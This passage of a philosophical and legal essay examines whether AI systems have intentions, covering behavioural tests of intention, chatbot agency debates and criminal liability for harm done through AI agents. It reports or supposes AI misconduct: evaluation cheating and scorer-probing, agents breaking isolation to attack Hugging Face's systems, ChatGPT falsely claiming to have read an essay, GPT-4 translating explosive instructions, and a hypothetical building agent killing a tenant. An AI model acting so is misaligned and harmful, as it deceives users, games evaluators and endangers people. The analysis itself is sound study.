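Two further conditions exclude side effects and lucky events. The setting being considered must be in *W* for the outcome in question, and both *Y* and *W* must be as small as possible. The sleeping user "watches" whatever the system recommends, so fixing that outcome adds nothing, and the smallest *W* leaves out the setting in which the user is asleep.

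Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, in their sense, then its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's model of the world. Roughly, this is because if the outcome would have been the same under the alternative policy, we would not need to hold it fixed.

### Testing game players and chatbots

An AI system's own model of the world is hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues also define a purely behavioural version of intention. Let *M* be the agent's environment and *M*′ the same environment with the outcomes in *Y* fixed. Let Γ(*M*) be the policy the agent follows once it has adapted to *M*. The agent intended the outcomes in *Y* if fixing them changes its policy, meaning Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*′), again with *Y* and *W* as small as possible.

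They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best available policy and prefers its actual policy to the alternative only when the actual policy is strictly better. The second assumption matters when the policies tie. Once delivery is guaranteed, both routes are worth 10 to the robot, and a robot that stayed on route A out of habit would seem not to have intended the delivery. Without the first assumption, the behavioural version applies to a very wide range of systems. For example, a thermostat that stops heating a room when something else keeps it warm would count as having intended to warm the room.

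In their first application, Ward and colleagues reinterpret other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. One agent learned the game on levels where it started at the left end and the coin was always at the right end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not.

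Placing a coin in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get but doesn't guarantee that the agent will get it. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every smallest set of outcomes is infeasible in practice. The experiment still gives good evidence that the first agent was not running to the end of the level just to get the coin.

They then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by changing its prompts:

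| What GPT-4 did at first | What the researchers changed | What GPT-4 did next | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It told a user with a suspected heart attack, who had asked about chewing aspirin, to call for emergency help. | The user adds that an ambulance is on its way. | It recommended aspirin, unless the user was allergic. | It intended the user to seek help. |
| Its instructions were to make the user say "banana", so it hinted at a long yellow fruit. | The user has already said "banana". | It agreed and stopped hinting. | It intended the user to say "banana". |
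| As above | The user says "apple" instead. | It went on hinting. | It did not intend the user to say "apple". |
| It translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. | The user adds that he already knows how to make C-4. | It refused to translate them. | It intended the user to learn how to make C-4. |

In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys, then returned to bananas once the user had said "monkey". This suggests that the test can detect intended means as well as ends.

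These demonstrations use single transcripts. Ward and colleagues do not report the number of trials or the success rate, and they count a change in the meaning of GPT-4's reply as a change of policy. Small changes in wording can alter what a language model writes, so it would take many repetitions to show that the guaranteed outcome made the difference.

The C-4 result looks wrong, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. If so, the new sentence changed its beliefs, and it had not intended to teach anyone to make explosives. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known from the start, and the new sentence made it give more weight to being harmless than to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user. Either way, the researchers changed GPT-4's beliefs or priorities as well as the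 outcome they meant to guarantee.

This makes the test hard to use on language models, because researchers usually have to tell the model in words that an outcome is guaranteed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the wider problem. We can interpret an animal's behaviour because we have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. But we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, which leaves its intentions "very underdetermined".

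### Agents that only react

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists Ward and colleagues' work among recent contributions but still describes consensus on a formal definition of intention as an open problem. It also mentions that a standard textbook called trying to define intention "the road to hell".

One disagreement is about whether an agent must foresee anything to have an intention. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of these programs use a model of the world to plan ahead. Others, called model-free, learn a policy and use it to look up what to do in each situation. A model-free agent seems unable to meet Ashton's original requirement that the agent foresee what its action could cause.

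Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, which appeared online in January 2025, argue that model-free agents can still have intentions. System 1 is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. People do many things intentionally out of habit without planning them, and the reward gives a model-free agent something like an aim. They admit that it may be a stretch to say the agent *believes* its action will achieve this aim, so they consider Duff's suggestion that people intend those effects whose absence would make their action a failure in their own eyes. Many agents estimate how much reward to expect, so a test could look for something like disappointment.

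They conclude that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only if we consider it together with the environment that trained it. This seems to imply that the first CoinRun agent was aiming for the coin, since its training rewarded it for getting the coin. Yet the agent ran past the coin as soon as it could. Ward and colleagues' different answer is better here, because an agent doesn't always learn to pursue what its training rewarded.

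Engineers build a "model-free" agent without a model of its environment, but the agent may still learn one and use it to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines such an agent, which learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The agent seems to have learned a model of the game and to use it internally to form and evaluate plans for where the boxes will go.

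### When the parcel arrives by accident

Suppose the robot takes route A, falls over and drops the parcel. A passer-by reads the address and carries the parcel to the right door. The robot chose route A because that route would get the parcel delivered, so it still meets the test for intending to deliver the parcel. The parcel has also arrived, but the robot did not deliver it intentionally. This is deviant causation, as in Chisholm's example of a nephew who intends to kill his uncle and runs him over by accident.

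The formal definition does not exclude this case, even though it considers settings one at a time. Suppose the robot's model contains 100 equally likely settings for route A. In 95 of them the robot carries the parcel to the door, in one it falls and the passer-by takes over, and in four the parcel never arrives. Route A is then worth 9.6 on average. If we guarantee delivery under route B only in the 95 ordinary settings, route B is worth 9.5. To make up the difference, we also have to guarantee delivery in the setting where the robot falls. The smallest *W* therefore includes that setting, and the definition implies that the robot "intentionally causes" the delivery there.

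Ward and colleagues' theorem about causes does not help either. Taking route A was a cause of the delivery, because on route B the robot would not have fallen and the passer-by would not have found the parcel. The formal definition excludes outcomes that would have happened whatever the agent did, but it includes those that the agent's choice causes through a freak chain of events.

Ward and colleagues say that the nephew did not intentionally cause his uncle's death, because he did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. That explanation works for the act of running over the pedestrian, but not for the nephew's earlier decision to set off for the house. He would have stayed at home if his uncle had been certain to die anyway, so he set off with the intention of killing his uncle. Setting off led to his uncle's death, but this was still not murder.

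None of this refutes their definition, because they say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. In Anscombe's terms, this is the further intention for which someone does something else. The robot did take route A with the intention of delivering the parcel. However, the phrase "intentionally causes" in the formal definition is misleading, because it sounds like a claim about how the delivery came about. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition and treats the test as showing whether *causing* the outcome was intentional. Someone who relied on that wording would conclude that the robot delivered the parcel intentionally.

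In law, another person's voluntary act can break the chain of causation between what someone did and what happened, and the passer-by's act might count. Ashton leaves this rule out of his definitions because it is hard to express in a causal model. Adding it would not be enough, though. If the robot fell and the parcel slid down a ramp to the right door without anyone intervening, the robot still would not have delivered it intentionally.

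The test gives some support to the factoring view, because it identifies the robot's intention using only its options, its values and the outcomes it expects, without mentioning intentional delivery. Holton can accept this, because he denies only that an intention and its outcome add up to an intentional action. The passer-by case supports him on that point. An investigator who has found both an intention to cause harm and the harm itself still has to show that the agent caused the harm by carrying out the intention. The test can't show this, because it gives the same result however the harm came about.

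### Changing the reasoning instead of the outcome

The test keeps the agent the same and changes what its options would achieve. We could instead keep the choice the same and change the agent, as moral philosophers do when they compare two doctors who give the same injection. Imagine a second robot that values only the broken vase. Like the first, it takes route A, delivers the parcel and breaks the vase. If we guarantee that the parcel will arrive, the first robot loses its reason to take route A, but the second does not. The test can therefore distinguish the robots' intentions even though their movements match.

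Researchers can change a language model's written reasoning and run the model again, which they cannot do with a person's thoughts. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes using this to test whether an agent's written reasoning produces its answers. The method replaces one step of the reasoning with a step that contradicts it, runs the agent again from that point and compares the new answer with the old one. If the answer stays the same, that is some evidence that the original step did not matter.

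This differs from the philosophers' comparison because the agent's answer can change. To hold the answer fixed, we would have to look only at runs in which the agent made the same choice. Suppose a robot writes that it will take route A to deliver the parcel. We change this to say that it will take route A to break the vase, and it takes route A again. The edit may have changed the robot's intention without changing its choice, or it may have had no effect on either. We can't tell which from its choice of route. To find out, we could guarantee that the parcel will be delivered whichever route the robot takes, and see whether it still takes route A.

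## Whether an AI system's actions show that it has intentions

Researchers use the tests in the last section to try to find out which outcome an agent was after. They assume that the agent has options, preferences and expectations, so the results will not persuade someone who doubts that a chatbot has any of these. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) try to answer that doubt without a test, starting from things anybody can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you. If you ask for help with a weekend in Paris, it suggests where to go and in what order. If you point out that it has credited a book to the wrong author, it acknowledges the mistake.

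From there they argue that whatever answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions. Whatever performs actions has intentions that give those actions their aim, and whatever has intentions has the goal of carrying them out. They argue similarly that whatever reliably gives correct answers has knowledge, and whatever has knowledge has beliefs. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

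Cappelen and Dever offer these steps as evidence, so they don't have to take sides between Holton and the causalists about what actions are made of. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there. They think an action is strong evidence of an intention in the same way, whether or not every action has to involve one.

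Much depends on Cappelen and Dever's starting point, which is that we should believe people who say that chatbots answer questions and suggest things, unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. They defend it by pointing out that people are very good at telling things with minds from things without them, with a success rate they put well above 99 per cent. People hardly ever think that a pavement has opinions or fail to notice that a colleague does. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist with simple text-matching rules, may have fooled some people, but only briefly. People have now talked to modern chatbots at enormous length and still describe them as answering and suggesting.

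Our success at judging intentions in everyday life may not carry over to chatbots. Until recently, almost everything that talked fluently was a person, so we have had little chance to learn whether we were detecting minds or only fluent talk. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we detect people rather than minds. They reply that readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But readers do this because the author has told them that the creature thinks. In Levy's evidence, adults used the language of intention to describe moving shapes, which also shows how easily people talk this way about things they know to be mindless.

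### Granting the answer and withholding the mind

Cappelen and Dever consider an opponent they call the atomist, who agrees that the chatbot Claude answered when someone asked it for the capital of Spain, but denies that anything follows about its mind. They reply that we learn what other people know and want from what they say and do, so anyone who refused to make such inferences would know very little about other people. If the atomist refuses to make them only about machines, he needs to give a reason. He also doesn't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right.

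Holton's view seems to give Cappelen and Dever a stronger reply to the atomist, though they do not argue this way. Suppose that answering a question, like murder on Holton's account, is not some behaviour with a mental state added. The atomist then can't remove the mental element and still call what is left answering, so anyone who accepts that Claude answered must accept the mental element too.

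However, the reply to the atomist works just as well on the factoring view. If murder is a killing plus a guilty mind, anyone who admits that the actor murdered his colleague also admits that he had a guilty mind. The reply needs only the premise that the deed *entails* the state of mind, which both sides in the dispute about murder accept. Holton's view affects only what the atomist can say next. On the factoring view, he can subtract the intention and say that Claude did whatever is left. On Holton's view, there is no remainder that would make up the deed again if we added an intention, but the atomist doesn't need one. Someone who doubts that a death was murder can still call it a killing, even if killing is not a component of murder.

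So the atomist only needs a weaker description of what Claude did, and the ordinary word "answer" provides one. Answering fails Holton's test for an intentional-action concept, because "she unintentionally answered my question" makes sense if, say, I overheard her talking to somebody else. In this respect "answer" is more like "kill", while "lie" and "apologise" are more like "murder". We can observe that Claude answers questions in this weak sense, which doesn't require intention. The atomist can accept this and still doubt that Claude answers in the sense that makes answering an action.

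Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also describe what chatbots do without assuming a mind. They argue that words can have meaning even if whoever produces them doesn't intend to communicate anything. Many philosophers hold that meaning requires such an intention. On that view, if chatbots have no such intentions, their output is meaningless, and it becomes hard to explain why we call some of it false. Some critics accept this and say that the meaning is an illusion on the reader's part. Stone and Stojnić give the example of a doctor who wants to remind his child about a test at four o'clock but texts a nurse by mistake. The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, because the words had a public meaning whatever he had in mind.

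The doctor did intend to say something to somebody, so his case shows only that words can mean what their author did not intend, not that they can have a meaning when no author intended anything. But the distinction between what a sentence means and what its author meant is useful here. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised an essay it had not opened. When she grew suspicious, it replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. On Stone and Stojnić's view, we can call that reply false without first deciding whether ChatGPT lied.

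### The sceptic's reversal

Cappelen and Dever argue that Claude has intentions because it answers questions, and they take answering a question to entail having an intention. A sceptic can accept this entailment but deny that Claude has intentions, and so conclude that Claude does not answer questions, at least in the full sense.

If answering a question in the full sense entails having an intention, nobody can consistently think it more probable that Claude answers questions in this sense than that it has intentions. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of the first and only 30 per cent sure of the second must change one of the figures. Logic alone doesn't determine whether she should raise the 30 or lower the 95.

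Cappelen and Dever illustrate the choice with another murder. We have a case against Smith for murdering Jones, who was shot, and someone objects that Smith does not own a gun. If Smith has signed a confession, and the objection rests only on the fact that fewer than half of the people in the area own guns, we should conclude that he has one. But if we suspected him only because he owed Jones money, and a careful search of his house and the local gun shop's records has found no sign of a gun, we should start to doubt that he did it. Cappelen and Dever think most sceptics about chatbots have only a general feeling that machines can't do such things, and no evidence comparable to the careful search.

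In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot be morally responsible. He thinks only an agent that makes commitments can be responsible for anything. Such an agent has to regard its actions as its own, and its mental states have to be about things *for the agent itself*. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output.

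He supports this by describing how the models work. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling rule then picks one, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness does not make anyone the author of anything. He says that models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the most consistent one are also selecting text statistically, without recognising anything as a reason.

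Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this rebuts only a bad argument for intentions. If we set the sampling rule to always pick the most probable token, we remove the randomness but are no closer to knowing whether the model intends anything. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict text that people have already written. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a further stage, in which people or other AI systems rate a model's replies and developers adjust the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. This may not create intentions, but describing training only as text prediction leaves out part of how the system came to behave as it does.

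Cappelen and Dever would also accuse Keshet of the "just an X" fallacy, their term for inferring from the fact that a system predicts text that it does nothing else. A van Gogh is plant pigment suspended in oil, but it is also a great painting. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, but this does not help Keshet, because people do the same and nobody concludes that they have no intentions. Keshet adds that the model cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding, but a defender of machine intentions would want evidence of that.

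Even if he is right about responsibility, a system might have intentions without being morally responsible. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), moral responsibility requires a rich kind of agency that includes the ability to think in moral terms. Most animals lack this ability but still have the simpler agency that free will requires. For example, a cat stalking a bird is surely trying to catch it, even though the cat is not to blame for doing so.

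Stone and Stojnić's reasons for doubt bear more directly on intention. Developers train a chatbot to get high scores from a "reward model", which estimates how much human raters would like a text. The reward model scores particular wordings in particular conversations, so it may not consistently favour texts that convey one fact over texts that convey another. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot is trying to get any fact across. Philosophers also usually set a very demanding standard for the intention to communicate, on which the speaker must aim to change the listener's mind by getting the listener to recognise that aim. A system could fail to meet this standard and still intend something simpler, such as deleting a file.

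Their other argument would apply to simpler intentions too. Someone who forms an intention commits herself to it and stops considering options that conflict with it, but a system that just picks whatever scores best has no obvious need to commit itself to anything. However, the search for the best scores took place in training, and the system that training produced may work differently. Cappelen and Dever compare training to natural selection, since both keep what succeeds and discard what fails, and they think training can give a system aims of its own. Natural selection produced people who make plans and stick to them, so how a system came about does not show whether it can do the same.

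### Whether a system can intend a little

Some philosophers accept the ordinary way of talking about chatbots as a starting point but do not go as far as Cappelen and Dever. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think we may attribute mental states to a chatbot unless we find a reason not to, as long as the states do not require much of whatever has them, as with knowledge, belief and desire. They recommend more caution about conscious experience.

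One common reason for denying that models have such states is that their abilities are fragile. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she probably hasn't learned arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that some failures have other explanations. Language models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make odd mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", forgetting that it was Noah.

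It is less clear whether intention belongs on their list of undemanding mental states. If intending to do something only means having a goal that guides one's behaviour, it requires little more than desire does. If it means being committed to a plan, as it does for Bratman, it requires much more. If it means owning a commitment in Keshet's sense, hardly any animal has intentions.

Goldstein and Levinstein work in the opposite direction from Cappelen and Dever. They start with existing theories of belief and desire and check whether language models meet the conditions those theories set. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but no decisive evidence that the models are disposed to act in the way that beliefs and desires require. They think this depends on whether a chatbot's output is stable enough to be best explained by its pursuit of goals, and they describe the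 way models play games as suggestive. If they are right, the weakest step in Cappelen and Dever's argument is the one from answering to acting, which the atomist also rejects.

We could also stop looking for a yes or a no. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing its surroundings, itself and the things it could do
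- having goals
- forming expectations about what its options are worth
- making decisions
- planning, and keeping track of how a plan is going
- learning from results
- doing all this without outside control

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when the floor gets dusty has a little of this, and a person has a lot. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes a similar approach to speech. Some philosophers think that nobody can make an assertion unless others can penalise them for getting it wrong, and that nothing counts as a penalty for a chatbot. The paper calls chatbots "proto-asserters" and compares them to children, whom we hold to our standards before they can fully answer for what they say.

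This seems sensible for capacities, but it helps less with words for particular actions. A system may be able to plan to some extent, but an investigator who asks whether it lied to a particular customer usually needs a yes or a no.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) bases its account on whether people have given a system a place in their practice of holding speakers to what they say, rather than on the system's capacities. If this is right, studying the system could not settle the dispute. The idea is plausible for assertion, because people can decide whether a chatbot's statements commit anyone. It is less plausible for intention, because people can't make it true that a machine had a plan by agreeing that it did.

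### What could break the tie

To choose between the two directions of argument, we need evidence about intention that doesn't depend on first calling the output a deed. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists what an intention does for whoever has it, following Bratman. We can turn the list into things to look for in the record of an AI agent whose job is to repair a faulty program:

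| What an intention does | What to look for in the agent |
|---|---|
| It gives the person a problem to solve, namely how to carry it out. | The agent works out steps that nobody gave it. |
| It rules out other intentions that conflict with it. | The agent turns down a shortcut that would undo an earlier repair. |
| The person keeps track of whether she is succeeding. | The agent runs the program after each change, and tries something else if it still fails. |
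| It need not include every side effect she expects. | The agent expects the program to become slower, but does nothing to bring this about if it stays fast. |

An agent that did all this over a long task would be a much better candidate for having intentions than a chatbot that names the capital of Spain. The chatbot finishes too soon to persist, change its approach or give anything up. That example, Cappelen and Dever's favourite, is therefore one of the weakest for showing that an AI system has intentions.

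A sceptic can say that the agent has only learned to write what persistent people write. Cappelen and Dever reply with a story based on Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was really watching his trainer's reactions. In their story, a man proves theorem after theorem by watching his audience in the same way. Hans could do very little, but at some point this man counts as a mathematician with an unusual method. Similarly, they say, a system might plan *by* recalling how people talk about planning. This reply is reasonable if the system is flexible enough, but then its flexibility is the evidence for its intentions, and a single correct answer isn't enough to show that it has them.

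#### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also look for intentions inside a model. One method uses a probe, a small program that learns to detect some feature of the world from the numbers inside a network. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. From the model's internal numbers, probes could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Memorisation can't easily explain this, because the model did equally well at games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves that the researchers had left out of its training.

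Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that what models output depends on such internal states. But a record of the board is more like a belief than an intention, because it has to fit the board and not the other way round. The Sokoban-playing agent is a closer example, since it seems to make plans. But it plays only one game, and its plans for moving boxes are little evidence of what a chatbot is doing when it gives advice.

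An intention should organise several steps at once, so finding a state that predicts what a system will do next would not be enough to show that it has one. Any system about to produce a word is in some state from which we could predict the word, just as we can predict where a falling piano will land. Suppose researchers found a state inside the repair agent that seemed to represent "make the program pass its tests", and changed it to "make the program faster". If the state was an intention, the agent should then take different steps, check different results and stop at a different point. If only the next few words changed, the state was probably something less than an intention.

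Cappelen and Dever do not think that this kind of research can reveal the mental states of language models. They point out that nobody studies neurons to discover that other people have rich mental lives. But hardly anyone doubts that they do. When we do doubt whether someone acted intentionally, for example because he may have been having a seizure, we welcome evidence about what was happening in his brain. Many people doubt that chatbots have mental states, so evidence from inside the system ought to be given some weight.

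### "Cheating" and motive in two investigations

Evaluators have to describe what AI agents do before philosophers have settled whether those agents have intentions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

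In everyday use, "cheat", like "lie" and "murder", implies something about the person's state of mind. If a student copies from an answer sheet because she thinks it is part of the question paper, she has broken a rule, but most people would hesitate to say that she cheated. An evaluator who used the word in this sense would have to decide, for every run, what the model had in mind.

Evaluators can estimate a model's time horizon without deciding whether it intended to cheat. They need to know whether it did each task or got its score by a route that the designers had ruled out. They can define such routes without mentioning intention, and count those runs as failures even if the model misunderstood the rules. The estimate can therefore change more than twentyfold depending on how they treat "cheating", even though nobody has shown that the model meant to cheat. Showing that the model is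 dishonest would require further evidence, for instance that it had acknowledged the rule or tried to hide what it did.

The other case is about a motive. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

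In Anscombe's terms, METR was describing the further intention with which the agents broke in. The kind of evidence it examined can support such a claim, because the two motives would normally lead to different behaviour. An agent that wants the answers has no reason to continue once it has them, but one that wants to understand the scorer has a reason to keep studying how it awards marks. The agents' messages to each other are also relevant, although an agent's written reasoning may not be what produces its behaviour. A motive that fits the group may also not fit every member, since some of the 700 could have joined only because another agent's message told them to.

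Keshet would say that talk of motives is only a convenient way to predict what such systems do. But even on his view, METR's conclusion matters for designing the next test. Hiding the answers better might prevent another attack if the agents were after the answers, but probably not if they wanted to understand the scorer.

The murderous actor's messages are good evidence against him even if Holton is right to reject the factoring view and murder has no separable mental part. An AI agent's plans can be good evidence in the same way. But a plan and a matching outcome are not enough for an intentional action, as with the robot that dropped its parcel. An agent might plan to delete a log to hide a mistake, then delete it by accident during a routine clean-up to free disk space.

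This kind of mistake is easier to make when hundreds of agents act at once, because the agent that wrote down the clearest plan may not be the one that did the damage. The investigator has to find out which agent issued the harmful command and for what purpose. It would also help to know what the agent did next. If the log had survived the clean-up, an agent that ran the clean-up to delete the log would probably have tried again, while one that only wanted disk space would have moved on.

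## Legal responsibility when an AI agent causes the harm

Even when an investigator knows which AI agent issued a harmful command, and for what purpose, a court still has to decide whether anybody is guilty. The intention to kill may belong to a person who gave a program an instruction and left it to carry out the killing. If murder is a mental element plus an outcome, it seems that a prosecutor could combine the person's intention with the death the program caused. Lawyers faced a similar question long before computers, because people have often used other people as unwitting instruments.

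### Murder through someone who knew nothing

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, saying it was medicine, and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to the federal criminal code, uses the case to explain the doctrine of innocent agency. The boy had no idea what he was doing, so the law treats his act as the act of the baby's mother. She intended the death, so she was guilty of murder.

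The code enacts this doctrine. A person commits an offence if she has the required state of mind for each physical element and procures conduct by someone else that would have been an offence if she had engaged in it herself. She can also carry out part of the conduct herself. In one of the guide's examples, a fraudster posts a false order for goods and sends an unwitting helper to collect them. The fraudster's deception and the helper's obtaining of the goods together make up the offence of obtaining by deception.

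The drafters listed mental and physical elements separately and allowed them to come from different people, which is some of the best legal evidence for the factoring view. Anyone who denies that murder has separable parts has to explain how a court could find one part in a mother and the other in a child.

A defender of Holton can reply that the mother murdered her baby by handing over the vial, so we don't need to combine her intention with the act of the nurse's son to get a murder. A nephew who posts his uncle poisoned whisky is a murderer even though the uncle pours and drinks it himself. We don't think of that murder as the nephew's intention joined to the uncle's deed. The nurse's son is like the uncle, except that he poisoned someone else rather than himself.

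The code also requires the person with the guilty mind to *procure* the other person's conduct, which according to the guide means intentionally causing it or bringing it about. If the boy had found a different poison in his mother's cupboard, the baby's mother would have wanted the death and the boy would have caused it, but she would not be a murderer because she would not have procured his conduct. So the statute links the mental element to the outcome through another intentional action, roughly as Holton would expect.

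This definition of procuring doesn't fit *Michael* very well. The mother asked the nurse to give the poison but never asked the boy to do anything, so it is hard to say she intentionally brought about what he did. The case better fits the repaired definition of murder, on which an act that carries out the killer's intention causes a death. The mother handed over the vial in order to kill, and the baby died because she did. She hadn't planned for the poison to reach the baby the way it did, but the four men in *Thabo Meli* hadn't planned for their victim to die of exposure either.

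If that is right, the court could have convicted her without treating the boy's act as hers. In *Innocent Agency and Causation*, Glanville Williams (1992) holds that the doctrine makes the instigator the perpetrator only where we can regard the innocent agent's act as the instigator's own. He adds that discussions of the doctrine should pay attention to causation. In a reply, *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, Alldridge (1992) accuses him of relying on an unorthodox view of how acts relate to mental states. A supporter of the factoring view should probably rely on causation rather than on regarding the boy's act as hers, which needs a further reason.

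The law also limits when one person's mental state can be combined with another person's conduct. Some offences apply only to public officials. If an outsider uses threats to make an official abuse her office, the outsider supplies the dishonest purpose and the official supplies the conduct, but he is not guilty of that offence under the Australian section because he couldn't have committed it himself. In *R v Cogan and Leak*, by contrast, an English court held that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife through an unwitting man, although the law at the time did not allow a husband to be convicted of raping his wife himself.

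### Telling an AI agent to kill

Suppose the uncle has an AI agent that orders his medicines and tells him when to take them. The nephew gains access to it and tells it, falsely, that the doctor has prescribed a much higher dose. The agent passes on the false dose, and the uncle dies. The nephew has done much the same as the mother in *Michael*.

The Australian section refers to the conduct of "another person", and an AI agent is not legally a person. The nephew is still unlikely to escape liability, because someone who uses a machine to kill has committed the killing himself. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposes three models of criminal liability for AI. The first, "perpetration-via-another", treats the machine as the innocent agent of whoever uses it.

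The nephew's liability is less clear if he tells the agent that he wants his uncle dead and the agent works out how to do it. A human nurse who did this would be a murderer, and the nephew would be her accomplice. Her free decision to kill might also break the chain of causation between his request and the death. If a court treated the AI agent's decision the same way, the nephew could argue that he had not killed anybody and that there was no guilty killer for him to have helped. So if Cappelen and Dever persuaded the judge that such systems are full agents, they might unintentionally help the nephew's defence.

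The Australian doctrine suggests a way to avoid this. Despite its name, it requires proof only that the defendant procured the conduct, not that the agent was innocent. If courts or legislators extended it to AI agents, a court could hold the nephew responsible without deciding what the agent knew or intended.

An instruction to kill and a matching death would still not be enough for murder. Suppose the agent rejects the false prescription. A month later, a fault makes it omit a warning about two medicines that are dangerous together, and the uncle dies. The nephew wanted his uncle dead, and the agent caused the death, but the nephew is guilty only of an attempt because his instruction played no part in the death. This is like the case in which he runs his uncle over while looking at the radio, except that here the agent causes the death instead of the nephew.

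### When the agent chooses a lethal means

Suppose a landlord tells the AI agent that runs her building to empty one of the flats by the end of January. She expects it to write letters and perhaps offer the tenant money. The tenant refuses to leave, so the agent turns off his heating. When he plugs in an electric fire, the agent cuts off his power. He is ill and dies of cold. The agent's log includes a note that his death would also empty the flat.

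Innocent agency can't make the landlord a murderer, because it attributes only the agent's conduct to her, and she is still judged on her own state of mind. To convict her of murder, the law would also have to attribute the agent's apparent intention to her.

Courts already do something like this when they convict a company by attributing an employee's state of mind to it, or by combining what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, call this an explicit legal fiction. Combining mental states works better for knowledge than for intention. If one clerk knows that a parcel contains acid and another knows that it is going to a school, it makes some sense to say that the company knew both facts. But if one clerk wants an empty flat and another wants a lower heating bill, combining their wishes does not produce an intention to kill. Such fictions are also easier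 to accept when the penalty is a fine. It would be very hard to justify giving the landlord a life sentence because of a note in a program's log.

Under existing law, her guilt would depend mainly on what she knew. If she realised the agent might cut off a sick man's heating but she let it run anyway, she may be guilty of a reckless killing, which the Model Penal Code usually treats as manslaughter. If the possibility never occurred to her, she may have been negligent, or she may not have been at fault.

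#### Objective standards for the people behind the program

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that liability should not depend on what an AI program intended. They think that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so if liability depends on intention, people might escape it by getting a program to act for them.

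Ayres and Balkin propose two rules. First, the law should, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a human defendant would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program should have to behave reasonably. If the law already holds people to a stricter standard, such as the very high standard of care for managing another person's money, that standard should also apply when a program does the work.

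They argue that the law examines people's states of mind mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v Colorado*, for example, the United States Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to prove that the defendant understood he was putting others in fear, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit.

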